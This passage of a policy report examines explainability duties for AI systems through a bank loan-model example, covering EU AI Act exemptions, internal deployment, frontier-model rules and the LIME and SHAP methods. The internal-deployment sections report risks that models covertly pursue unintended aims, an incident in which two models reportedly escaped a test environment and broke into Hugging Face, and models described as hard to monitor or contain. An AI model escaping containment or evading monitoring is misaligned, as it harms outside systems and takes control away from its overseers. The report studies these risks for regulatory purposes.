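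Counterfactuals reveal less than a formula does, which makes them attractive to companies with secrets to protect. The applicant can still work out from the first two lines of the table that a euro of income counts twice as much as a euro of debt. A few letters would reveal far less about a neural network with dozens of inputs.

They also don't replace an American adverse-action notice, because the notice must name the principal reasons and the table doesn't show whether income or debt was the main one. Feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the decision, is closer to what the notice requires. But a notice that lists "income too low" as a reason leaves out the €5,000.

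### What the bank needs from its supplier

How much the bank can explain depends on the access its supplier gives it, which was the lender's difficulty in the SCHUFA case. If the supplier has sealed the formula inside software, the bank can still find counterfactuals by submitting slightly different figures until the score reaches 560. Three test cases would reveal the whole formula. An applicant with no income or debt scores 440, adding €1,000 of income raises the score to 444, and adding €1,000 of debt instead lowers it to 438. The bank could then also name the principal reasons for its decision, provided its contract allowed such testing.

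With a neural network, the bank could still search for counterfactuals, but it could not learn how the network works from three test cases. It would depend on the supplier for an explanation tool and for evidence that the tool's output was accurate. The search is expensive if the supplier charges for every score, and impossible if the supplier's software collects some of the inputs directly, for instance from a credit agency, and doesn't let the bank change them. If the supplier replaces the model each month without keeping the old versions, nobody can reconstruct a refusal from last spring.

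European law puts most of this risk on the bank. A bank that runs the model itself owes the applicant an explanation, and the Court has ruled that complexity does not excuse it from giving one. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, the supplier has only a conditional duty to tell the bank about explanation features. A large bank can require the missing items in its purchase contract: access for test queries, a list of the factors behind each score, and copies of old versions. A small lender may have to accept the supplier's standard terms, and would then find out what it can't explain only when a refused applicant asks.

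## Whether duties should begin before release

When a bank has to explain why it refused a loan, its supplier has long since finished the model. Some people therefore want to require developers to inform outsiders during development. Others think the law should largely apply only once a system is in use. The EU AI Act mostly follows the second approach but requires more from developers of the most capable models.

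### The exclusion for research and development

Article 2(8), in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a system or model goes on the market or into service. If the supplier trains 40 versions of the loan model on old records and sells one, the Act never applies to the other 39. Other EU law still does, so the supplier must follow data-protection law when handling the borrowers' records.

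*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), by Pistillo of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points to recital 25, under which a provider must still comply with the Act once a system developed under the Article 2(8) exemption goes on sale or into use. The provider would then have to show that it had checked its data for bias and set its test thresholds in advance, although no authority could have asked about either at the time. The exemption therefore does little to lower the standard for the finished product, but it prevents authorities from examining the design until it is complete.

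The exclusion in Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so it would not apply if the bank let version 12 decide 500 new applications as a trial. A refusal would affect applicants just as much as one from a finished model. Testing the model on old applications in the supplier's office would stay outside the Act. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers shadow mode, where nobody acts on the scores.

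A system can also go into service without being sold, because the Act's definition includes supplying a system "for own use". A bank that built its own loan model would therefore fall under the Act when it started scoring applicants, though the postponed high-risk rules would not apply to it until December 2027.

### The case for leaving development alone

The simplest reason not to impose duties before release is that most prototypes harm no one. A loan model that never leaves the supplier's computers can't affect anyone's loan application. If the supplier had to report on each of its 40 versions, the authority would receive 39 reports on discarded models, and engineers might try fewer designs to avoid the paperwork, even skipping the readable points table.

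Developers may also not know yet what a system will be used for. ITI (2022), a trade association for technology companies, argued that requirements before deployment would be "difficult, if not impossible, to efficiently implement". The developer of a general-purpose tool doesn't know who will use it, on what data, or whom the results will affect, so ITI wanted the deployer to make the disclosures. This argument is fair for a language model that could end up drafting emails or reading payslips, but much weaker for the loan model, because the supplier knows from the start that it will score borrowers.

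Lawmakers can also set rules too early. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) warns that a definition of AI that looks broad in 2025 may be irrelevant by 2027, and that the Act needs ways to adjust as its effects become clear. A detailed duty at the design stage would be especially likely to become outdated, since design methods change fastest.

ITI's other main concern was that disclosing source code could reveal trade secrets and help malicious people manipulate a system, without showing how the system reached a decision. One of its proposed remedies was to allow transparency requirements only after deployment. Early disclosure carries an extra commercial risk, because a rival can gain more from plans than from a product already on sale. But this is mainly an argument against publishing the information, since a developer could give it to an authority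 in confidence, as companies must already do when they claim that explaining a decision would expose a trade secret. A confidential file can still leak, and a list of an unreleased model's weaknesses would interest attackers.

ITI itself said that one possible aim of transparency is to help regulators and auditors evaluate a system's safety. Such an evaluation is most useful before the system can hurt anyone.

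Cost is another consideration. The Korean news report *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026) gives an estimate of €29,300 per system per year for complying with the Act. A supplier with 20 client banks could spread that cost at €1,465 per bank, while a start-up with one client would have to recover all of it from that client. The figure covers compliance as a whole, so it doesn't show how much a duty to report earlier would add.

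The European Commission promoted its wider Digital Omnibus package as saving €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). But the package also amends the GDPR and the rules on cookies and data sharing, so only part of that saving would come from changes to the AI Act.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that postponing the rules did not fix them. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she points out that the technical standards companies could use to prove compliance are still unfinished. The standards are also supposed to work in fields as different as health care and policing, so one that suits hospitals may mean little to the police. More broadly, she worries that uncertainty favours companies with "enough lawyers, money and time to navigate it".

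This would affect the loan model's supplier most at the design stage. If it chooses a neural network this year and the transparency standard comes out next year, it may have to rebuild the model. However, Raposo mostly objects to unclear rules, and a short, clear duty before release might cost a small company less than a vague one afterward.

The Act does offer a voluntary way to involve an authority early, the regulatory sandbox, in which a company develops and tests a system under official supervision for a limited time. Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer. A participant that follows the agreed plan in good faith is safe from administrative fines, but it remains liable for any harm and gets no tax relief or similar reward. It may also be unclear which authority is in charge when a project falls under several laws. The 2026 amendment gave member states another year, until August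 2027, to open their first sandboxes, and added an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to smaller companies.

### Risk that begins inside the company

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced models can have substantial effects before customers use them, contrary to an assumption behind the argument that prototypes harm no one. They expect companies to use these models internally first, and sometimes only internally, for example to write code or help with AI research. This "internal deployment" is already more than a last check before launch, since Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

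A model used inside the company that built it may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the public version. Stix and colleagues describe two main dangers. The first is that a model helping to build its successor might covertly pursue aims its developers did not intend, and the company might lose control of the process. The second is that a company might gain so much economic and political power from its internal models that it threatens democratic institutions before anyone outside notices.

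They recommend that companies test for the first danger before internal use, restrict who may use the model, and set up two internal bodies to oversee it. They also want companies to write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Companies usually publish system cards at release. Because this earlier card would not be public, the objection about trade secrets is much weaker.

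In April 2025 this argument rested largely on forecasts. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The incident shows that a test can harm outsiders if the model can act on other people's computers. A loan model that only returns a score can't do that, which is a good reason not to impose the same early duties on both kinds of model.

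Outsiders also have fewer ways to find out about internal use. When a model is public, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that none of this happens while a model is used only inside the company, so a regulator may not know there is anything to ask about. The paper contrasts AI with nuclear plants, which have government inspectors on site, and with medicines, whose makers submit trial plans and results to the FDA before and during testing. People who compare opaque AI with medicines and conclude that results matter more than explanations should also consider how early drug regulators get involved.

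### What recital 97 exempts

The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* addresses purely internal use of general-purpose models. A copy of the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) sets out three conditions for an exemption when a provider builds its own model into its own system:

- the company uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others;
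- the use doesn't affect people's rights;
- the model does not pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

A small language model that the loan supplier built and used only to sort its own meeting notes would probably be exempt. Using the same model to prepare data for the bank's scores would fail the first condition and perhaps the second. Models with systemic risk are never exempt on this ground, because the recital states that they "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

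The recital doesn't settle the matter, because it excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. Suppose a company has its best unreleased model write code for the next one. The company could call this development, while a regulator could reply that the company is already using the model for practical work. Recitals also aren't binding, and the Act's articles don't explicitly mention internal deployment.

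Pistillo thinks the Act probably does cover a model that its developer uses internally. A separate exclusion, Article 2(6), protects systems built and used solely for scientific research, but he doubts that it covers work to improve a commercial product. He borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law based on the scale and purpose of research. Training a small model to study how networks compute would be scientific research, while finding ways to use the company's chips more efficiently would be product development. He admits that scale is an uncertain guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is both scientific and enormous. Kwon and Casper also think that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify for the exclusion. Pistillo still considers the question open, and only the Court of Justice can settle it.

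### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models, with some relief for open-source ones. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must prepare a technical file covering the model's architecture, training, data and energy use, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI, if the Office asks. The provider must also give a separate set of documents to companies that build on the model, without waiting for a request, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties begin when the model goes on the market.

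A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply. It includes a Model Documentation Form, which the law firm Sidley describes as an easy way for providers to record the required information. Signatories to the code's transparency chapter promise to keep this documentation current (European Commission, 2025). If the loan supplier used a general-purpose model to read payslips, it would receive the parts of the documentation meant for companies like itself. These would describe the model's intended tasks and training data, but not why the model misread a particular payslip.

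Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers can usually work this out in advance with a common rule of thumb:

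training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A company that has planned such a run knows this total before training starts, so the Commission could hear of the model months before release. Raposo objects that only a few leading developers can judge with confidence whether a model exceeds the threshold. But those are mostly the developers the rule is meant for, and a small company is unlikely to spend that much on computing by accident.

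A notification need not reveal much about what the model can do. The code requires signatories to provide that information in a Model Report, which they send to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced its systemic risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code also requires a full risk assessment before other major deployment decisions, such as a significant update.

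If a model stays inside the company, the AI Office sees much less. It mainly receives the company's safety framework, which Kwon and Casper describe as a high-level account of procedures, and reports of serious incidents. According to the law firm BCLP, these reports are due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code requires companies to reassess a model when its abilities change materially, but the company decides what counts as material.

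The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply.

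*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including companies' figures for computing power and their test results.

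### California, New York and the federal government

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use more explicitly than EU rules do. Both require large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, including risks from using the models internally. Developers must also send the state a confidential summary of their internal-use risk assessments every quarter. But they don't have to publish a report on a new model until they make the model available to others.

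A developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model or to "use it extensively internally". Kwon and Casper criticise both laws for not defining "extensively". The word could refer to the number of employees who use the model, the hours it runs, or how much the company depends on its work. If use grows from 10 engineers in March to 1,000 by June, the company may also never make a single decision that counts as deployment.

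The quarterly summaries have limits too. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then retrains it a little each day and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more, even though no single change seemed worth reporting. The state eventually receives a summary but not the underlying test data, and neither law provides an independent way to verify the summary.

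New York does more than California to identify the developers it regulates. Developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and must renew the registration every two years. California has no register, but it protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report concerns. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the New York law.

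In the US, a June 2026 executive order instead called for a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Officials who can try a model may learn things that a company's summary leaves out, but 30 days before release is late to ask for a different design.

The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework,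 so outsiders can't tell what the government checks.

| Rule | What authorities learn, and when | What the public learns | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Technical file, on request after release | Summary of training content | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code | Notice within two weeks of the threshold; Model Report before release, from signatories; serious incidents | No Model Report by right | In force and enforceable; signing the code is voluntary |
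| California SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of internal-use risk; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Safety framework; report when a new model is released | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Registration before development; quarterly summaries; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at imminent risk | Safety framework; report when a new model is released | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect in January 2027 |
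| US federal framework | Access to the model up to 30 days before release | Nothing guaranteed | Voluntary; details undisclosed |

These rules would do almost nothing for the bank's applicants, because they concern severe risks from general-purpose models. But they show that a legislature can require information before release without requiring publication. New York's register requires the least information before development, and an authority could use it to identify which companies to question.

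### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently agreed to give some outsiders internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

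OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. However, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

Evaluators who work inside a company can follow changes between quarterly summaries and ask about models the public has never heard of. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates these evaluators' independence and power. A bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate the scope of their work, and examiners report to an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can publish criticism, but it has no legal power to stop Anthropic from using a model. Evaluators who depend on an invitation may also hesitate to publish something that could keep them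 from being invited again.

Access of this kind will matter more if companies release fewer models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported on 24 November that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

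If a company used its best model only internally, it would never reach the stage when the EU code requires a Model Report, California and New York require a public report, or the federal framework provides for access. The two states would still receive their summaries, and authorities would still hear about serious incidents. Lawmakers could close much of this gap by tying the fuller reports to a model's abilities or to the start of regular internal use. They would then have to define "regular" more carefully than California and New York defined "extensively".

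## Why development teams seldom specify explainability early

Few companies seem to decide what people will need explained before they train a model, though nothing stops them from doing so. The evidence comes from interviews, small surveys and two close studies of teams at work, so it gives a better picture of why teams struggle than of how many try. The failure to decide early is partly neglect, which a law could penalise. But teams sometimes have good reason to wait, because nobody can tell what will need explaining until there is a working system to react to.

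### The Daimler Truck study

In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (July 2026), Habiba, Mauser and colleagues watched eight practitioners at the vehicle maker Daimler Truck try to specify explainability from start to finish. They worked on a real driver-assistance feature, Active Side Guard Assist, which monitors the area beside a truck and is compulsory under European safety rules. The participants, who were engineers and researchers, talked aloud as they worked so that the research team could record where they got stuck.

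The participants had to find out what people needed explained, write this down as requirements, and then check them. At each step they split into groups of two or three, and each group used a different established technique. After the first step, the participants and researchers merged the results into one document. The participants then formed new groups, which used this document for the second step.

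| Step | Technique | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding needs | Interviews | People meant different things by "explanation" and had no shared terms |
| | Brainstorming | Talk drifted to familiar properties of the system, and a few people dominated |
| | Task analysis, which breaks a user's work into steps | Nobody could tell where in the work an explanation belonged |
| Writing requirements | Structured sentences | Requirements overlapped with fairness and accountability, and were hard to test |
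| | Use-case diagrams | The diagrams had no good place for a property that affects the whole system |
| | Softgoal graphs, which map how goals help or hinder each other | Trade-offs became visible, but the graphs were hard to manage |
| Checking | Structured user feedback | Vague requirements gave people nothing to measure |
| | Walkthroughs | Reviewers couldn't trace requirements back to a need |
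| | Compliance checking | Legal terms were too abstract, and openness conflicted with confidentiality |

The vagueness of the first step carried through to the last. If the group had agreed on "the system shall explain its warnings", one engineer might have pictured a driver with a second to react, and another an investigator reading the logs after a crash. If nobody noticed the difference, the written requirement would name neither person and set no test, so the reviewers would have nothing to check it against. Habiba and colleagues found that the reviewers often discussed whether the wording was clear, when they should have asked whether an explanation would help anyone understand or decide.

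Much of this looks like a failure of practice. If a template had required the group to state what needed explaining and to whom, they would have discovered their disagreement on the first day. But brainstorming also went badly because performance and safety are easier to measure and so got the attention.

Habiba and colleagues call the study's results preliminary. All eight participants came from one company, and only two or three people used each technique, too few to show which is best. No lawyers were present to interpret the legal terms, and none of the participants were truck drivers. The researchers didn't run the same exercise on another property, such as cybersecurity, so some of the trouble may be common to all requirements of this kind. Because they asked for explainability requirements, the study can't show how often teams write them unprompted.

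### What builders and their managers care about

For *AI Transparency in Practice*, a Mozilla Foundation report, Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky (2023) surveyed 52 people who build AI systems and interviewed seven more. These builders worked on transparency mainly to debug their models and improve accuracy, and much less to help the people affected understand a decision. Their organisations' leaders rarely prioritised it. One interviewee said management would enforce transparency only if it became mandatory. Of the 52 surveyed, 31 could veto a decision about an AI system and the other 21 could only advise.

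The survey probably understates the problem, because all its respondents already worked on transparency. It is also old, and only 19 people completed all 48 questions. Legal compliance and audits were among the least cited of 12 motives for the work, but that ranking may have changed, because the EU had not yet adopted the AI Act in March 2023.

A company can have sound reasons for giving explainability low priority. If customers pay for accuracy and no one penalises a poor explanation, the supplier of the loan model gains little by promising a good one. Its engineers may also doubt that they could keep the promise. Of the 19 respondents who answered a question about tools for explaining models, none fully trusted the results and 12 distrusted them outright.

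Earlier interviews suggest that teams give explainability higher priority when someone with influence asks for it. For *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists, one of whom built models of creditworthiness and loan losses. He often restricted the form of his models so that he could derive explanations from them, and his customers usually preferred this even though it made the predictions worse. His employer also had to follow a set development process for regulators to accept its models. He is only one person, but his case is close to the bank's.

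Vogelsang and Borg noticed that data scientists were making most of the design decisions, including ones that depend on what users need. Researchers were focused on explaining finished models, and nobody was specifying which situations called for an explanation.

The 19 practitioners Chazette and colleagues interviewed three years later were more optimistic. Each drew their company's development process, then designed one for an imaginary self-driving car that had to explain itself. They judged that activities such as analysing who needs explanations would fit into ordinary projects. However, the interviewers had first given them a definition of explainability, which is where the Daimler Truck engineers got stuck, and a list of possible activities. The exercise also didn't require them to compete for a real budget.

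### Needs that appear only with a working system

Even a well-run team may ask the right people and get no useful answer. Sporsem and colleagues followed one such team for 18 months at the Norwegian hospital where clinicians came to trust a tool through a simple graph. The tool estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The developers had already finished the model when they asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, and the clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups.

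The development team showed clinicians predictions without explanations and waited for questions. For the first infant, the tool gave a risk of 1%, and the clinicians agreed and asked nothing. For the second, it also gave 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried about the child, and one asked whether she could see what the model had used. The developers then watched three clinicians settle a disagreement about another child by replaying ten seconds of video until they all saw the same sign.

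That gave the team its requirement, so it built a graph of the estimated risk for each five-second stretch, which let clinicians replay the suspicious parts and judge for themselves. For the third infant, they replayed the last 30 seconds and found a clenched fist, which is usually harmless without other signs. For the eighth, the tool estimated the risk at 76%, but the clinicians thought it was low. They watched the video again, did a further assessment and kept their view, but decided to follow the child more closely.

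The developers had expected to need a technical account of how the model worked internally, and admitted assuming that the clinicians wanted the same thing they did. If they had written a detailed requirement at the start, they would probably have specified the wrong kind of explanation. This is the best evidence that leaving a requirement open can be sensible.

The team may still have lost something by starting late. It could add the graph to a finished model because the graph needed only that model's outputs for short stretches of video. But if the clinicians had insisted on knowing which movements the model relied on, the team might have had to build a different one, since its attempts to extract such explanations had not satisfied them. The developers, mostly data scientists with little training in observing users, could also have tried a crude version on the clinicians before settling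 the design.

The case covers nine infants and three clinicians at one clinic, and two of the paper's co-authors were also informants. The clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on treatment, so the study can't show whether the graph improved their decisions. Sporsem and colleagues also warn that people who check a model this way may wrongly conclude that it reasons as they do.

Obaidi and colleagues describe an earlier industrial comparison in which interviews yielded more distinct needs per participant, for the time spent, than focus groups or surveys. That comparison did not include observation, the method that worked in the hospital. People also tend to say yes when asked whether they would like an explanation, because they don't think of the drawbacks. A bank that surveyed its customers might collect a long list of wishes without learning what a refused applicant would use.

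Better tools for writing requirements don't solve this problem. Obaidi and colleagues turned their writing guideline into a program that uses a language model to draft requirements and suggest corrections. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the program. The average time fell 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Some of that gain may have come from practice, since everyone used the program second. Eighteen developers compared the results and found no significant difference in quality.

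If a requirement takes less than two minutes to write, drafting time is hardly what holds teams back. The practitioners also started from needs that the researchers had taken from app reviews, which are only available once people have used an app. One requirement written with the program asked for explanations that would make a mathematics app easier to understand but didn't specify which parts were confusing, and rewording it couldn't have supplied that information.

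### Models with no fixed use, and buyers with no design stage

The developer of a general-purpose model may have no particular user to observe. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky point out that it is hard to know what to ask about a system without a definite purpose. The developer can specify general features, but a requirement about borrowers who are refused loans has to come from the company that builds a lending product on the model.

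A company that buys its model may never have a design stage of its own. The bank in the running example bought a finished scoring model, and by the time its staff thought about refusal letters, the supplier had already chosen the inputs and trained the network. The supplier could correctly say that only the bank knows its applicants, and the bank could correctly say that only the supplier could have built a different model, but neither would have written the explainability requirement.

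Builders may know no more about what users need explained when they design the next version. In the Mozilla survey, they used most of their transparency tools during development and heard little about how their systems behaved once clients were using them. If loan officers find a system's scores baffling, the people designing its replacement may not know.

### The late European standards

Teams in Europe also have reason to wait for the harmonised standards that will supply much of the EU AI Act's technical detail. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, a supplier that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. In May 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk systems. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN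 and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they then agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

By late October 2026 only one was ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, so it covers how a supplier organises its work. Digital Policy Alert dates its adoption to 12 July and its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October. The standards most relevant to explanation are further behind:

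| Subject | State of the standard |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Listed in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Not yet published |
| Transparency (prEN 18229-2) | Under development |
| Human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | Public comment closed on 7 October 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Not yet requested, as of October 2026 |

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists the logging standard as not published, and the date for human oversight comes from DIN (2026), the German standards institute. As late as March 2026 its Serbian counterpart, ISS (2026), listed a draft that treated transparency and human oversight together. The drafting is also hard to follow from outside. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the human-oversight draft, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports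 a request in late November for more openness from the bodies that write the standards.

The quality-management standard took three months to get from adoption to the Official Journal, because the European Commission reviews each standard before publication. At that pace, the standards bodies would have to adopt the transparency standard by the end of August 2027 for it to count when the rules start to apply to the loan model that December. A supplier has to choose its type of model well before then.

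EU banks welcomed the postponement of the high-risk rules, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). A supplier can reasonably wait to write requirements, up to a point, because one written now may not match the final standard.

But the late standards can't be the original cause. Transparency was already a low priority when Mozilla published its survey, two months before the Commission asked for any standards. Teams that only need a vocabulary can find one in the ISO/IEC documents on explainability and transparency, but following them brings no presumption of compliance. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) lists these documents as published. The European transparency standard will also leave some questions open. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as not specific to any sector, so a bank will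 probably still have to decide what an applicant it refuses should be able to understand.

### Which causes a legal duty could remove

| Cause | Choice or failure? | What a legal duty could do |
|---|---|---|
| Managers give explanation low priority | A choice that suits the company | Remove it, if someone enforces the duty |
| The team has no agreed meaning of "explanation" | Failure of practice | Mostly remove it, by requiring a named recipient and a test |
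| Users can't describe their needs in advance | Unavoidable at first | Require early trials with users, but not supply the answer |
| A general-purpose model has no fixed use | Unavoidable for its developer | Place the duty on whoever gives the model a use |
| The buyer had no design stage | A result of how companies buy software | Make buyers state their needs before purchase |
| Standards are late | Failure of the standards process | Nothing, until lawmakers or standards bodies supply the content |
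| Engineers distrust explanation tools | Often reasonable | Discourage use of the tools, but not make them reliable |

A duty is most likely to help by changing a team's priorities. The Mozilla interviewee's managers were waiting for one, and the credit modeller's case shows that customer demand can have the same effect. A loosely worded duty would help much less, because it would give the team another undefined term. The Daimler Truck participants who tried compliance checking couldn't tell what would satisfy the legal texts, even with the texts in front of them.

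A strict duty to specify explanations early is risky when needs emerge late. If the law had required the hospital team to settle its explanations before training the model, the team would probably have specified a technical account that the clinicians didn't want, and then had a legal reason to keep it. A better rule would require teams to specify early only what they can know early. The bank knows before buying a system that it will refuse some applicants and have to give them true reasons, so it can make the ability to provide those reasons a condition of purchase. It can leave the wording and length of the letter open until people like its applicants have read some samples.

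## Whether explanations report what the model did

A bank can send a refused applicant a clear letter that gives the wrong reason. American and European law both require the bank to give the reason the system actually used, so someone has to be able to check the letter's accuracy. With a points table, the bank can check the arithmetic, but with a neural network it usually has only a post-hoc explanation, which may not match what the network computed. Ramachandram and colleagues point out that most regulatory documents don't specify how to evaluate an explanation or which measures to report.

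### Fitting a simple formula around one applicant

LIME is one of the two best-known methods for explaining single predictions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, including one the bank can't open. To explain one refusal, the software:

1. makes many altered copies of the application by changing some of the inputs;
2. has the network score each copy;
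3. gives a copy more weight the more closely it resembles the real application;
4. fits a simple formula to the weighted scores, usually a sum of a few inputs with a number attached to each.

Those numbers are the explanation. With 5,000 altered copies, explaining a prediction on a laptop took under three seconds for a model of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes for a large image network.

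LIME can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist groups. The program was right 94% of the time on messages held back for testing, and a developer who saw only that figure would probably have released it. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either belief. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheist group.

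Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. LIME is designed only to match the model near one case. If the model behaves irregularly even there, there may be no simple formula that fits. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result, which a bank could easily do.

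Suppose the loan model sorts income and debt into low and high, and gives these scores out of 100:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| **Low income** | 40 | 20 |
| **High income** | 50 | 45 |

The cut-off is 35, so the bank refuses only applicants with both low income and high debt, who score 20. From a starting score of 50, low income alone subtracts 10 points and high debt alone subtracts 5, but the two together subtract 30. The other 15 points come from the combination. Any method that gives each input a single number has to divide those 15 points somehow, although the model never divides them.

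If LIME's formula gives all four kinds of applicant equal weight, it deducts 17.5 points for low income and 12.5 for high debt. It then predicts a score of 23.75 for the refused applicant, whose actual score was 20. If it gives almost no weight to applicants who differ from her in both respects, the deductions rise to 25 and 20. The formula then matches her score exactly, but it predicts 65 for someone with high income and low debt, whose actual score is 50. The two explanations differ only because the weights fall with distance at different rates, and the user has to choose the rate.

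With dozens of inputs, the software can't try every combination, so it draws a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Two runs on the same refusal could therefore list the reasons in different orders. The bank could make the software reuse the same sample, which would keep the letter consistent without making it more accurate.

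### Dividing the score among the inputs

SHAP, the other well-known method, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the inputs as the team and the score as the earnings. The method starts from a comparison group, switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much the score changes each time. These changes can depend on the order of the switches, so SHAP averages each input's changes over all possible orders.

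The Shapley formula for input i is:

share of i = sum over every set S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

In the formula, n is the number of inputs and |S| is the number in the set S. An exclamation mark after a number means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to that number, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The term v(S) is the average score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the comparison group. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

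With two inputs there are only two orders, and each counts for half. If the comparison group has high income and low debt, it starts at 50:

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 50 to 40: −10 | 40 to 20: −20 |
| Debt first | 45 to 20: −25 | 50 to 45: −5 |
| **Average** | **−17.5** | **−12.5** |

The two shares add up to −30, the full gap between 50 and 20. Income appears to be the main reason for the refusal. But the result changes if the same applicant is compared with someone else:

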